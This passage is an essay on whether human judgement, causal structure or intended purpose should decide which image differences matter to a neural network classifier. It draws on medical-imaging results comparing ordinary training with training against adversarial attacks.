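For some tasks, human judgement is the obvious standard. A program that sorts holiday photographs by what they show works if people agree with the result. If nobody can see a difference between two pictures of a panda, calling one of them a gibbon is a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues conclude from this that developers who want networks to share human standards have to build those standards into training, because the data alone will not supply them.

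A radiologist's opinion does not determine whether a patient has cancer. People can also be wrong about everyday pictures. Buckner cites an experiment in which people who briefly saw a slightly altered picture of a cat often mistook it for a dog. Human judgement would be a better general standard of similarity if networks that judge similarity as people do were also the most accurate on questions settled by other means, such as a biopsy.

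Causal structure offers an observer-independent standard for which changes matter. A cloudy area on an X-ray matters because pneumonia can produce it, whereas pneumonia does not affect the style of the letter marking the patient's left side. The standard explains why shortcuts fail when the source of the data changes, and it allows real features that people cannot perceive to count as relevant. Physicists use a similar idea when they rotate images of particle jets into a standard position before training, because a jet's direction should not affect its classification.

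The problem with the causal answer is that almost every difference has a cause. A lamp causes the lens flare, and the settings of an X-ray machine cause over-exposure. Knowing the cause of a difference does not settle whether anyone should care about it. People also do not always know the causes, especially where they most need a network's help. Buckner himself warns that it may be too strict to require that people can use a feature to control something. The causal answer would gain support if features that passed causal tests kept predicting well at new hospitals and in new uses, whatever people wanted from them.

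The third answer is that the purpose decides. Buckner argues that even whether something is an artefact can depend on purpose. Lens flares are usually a nuisance, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted hundreds of them in a *Star Trek* film. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, provide medical evidence. They compared networks trained in the ordinary way with networks trained against attacks, which rely less on non-robust features. These are the accuracies for two of their five tasks, averaged so that every class counts equally:

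| Task and training | Ordinary images | Artificially damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary training | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides, training against attacks | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary training | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, training against attacks | 72.6% | 60.9% |

If some of a clinic's images are damaged and the rest are not, training against attacks gives the better network for tissue slides when more than about 37% of images are damaged, and for retinal scans when more than about 24% are. Mouton and colleagues likewise conclude that the choice should depend on where people will use the network. Their evidence is limited to small images and artificial damage, and training against attacks did not give the best results on damaged images in their pneumonia task.

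The over-exposed X-ray gives the purpose answer the strongest kind of support, because people can agree on all the causal facts about two inputs and still rightly want different outputs. A diagnostic program should ignore the extra brightness, but a program that checks exposure should not. Purpose determines which differences matter, but whether two inputs differ in those ways is a question of fact. Once a hospital has decided to look for tumours, whether a faint spot is one depends on the patient's lung, and a radiologist's judgement is evidence about that. For tasks such as sorting holiday photographs, what people would say is itself the relevant fact.

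Purposes can also conflict or be too vague. A screening service may want fewer unnecessary recalls, while a patient may care more about a missed cancer, and they would then disagree about which small changes in an image should change the network's answer. A developer who states the purpose only after a test can excuse any failure by saying the network was never meant for such cases. A purpose therefore works as a standard only if somebody states the intended use, and which mistakes matter most, before testing begins.
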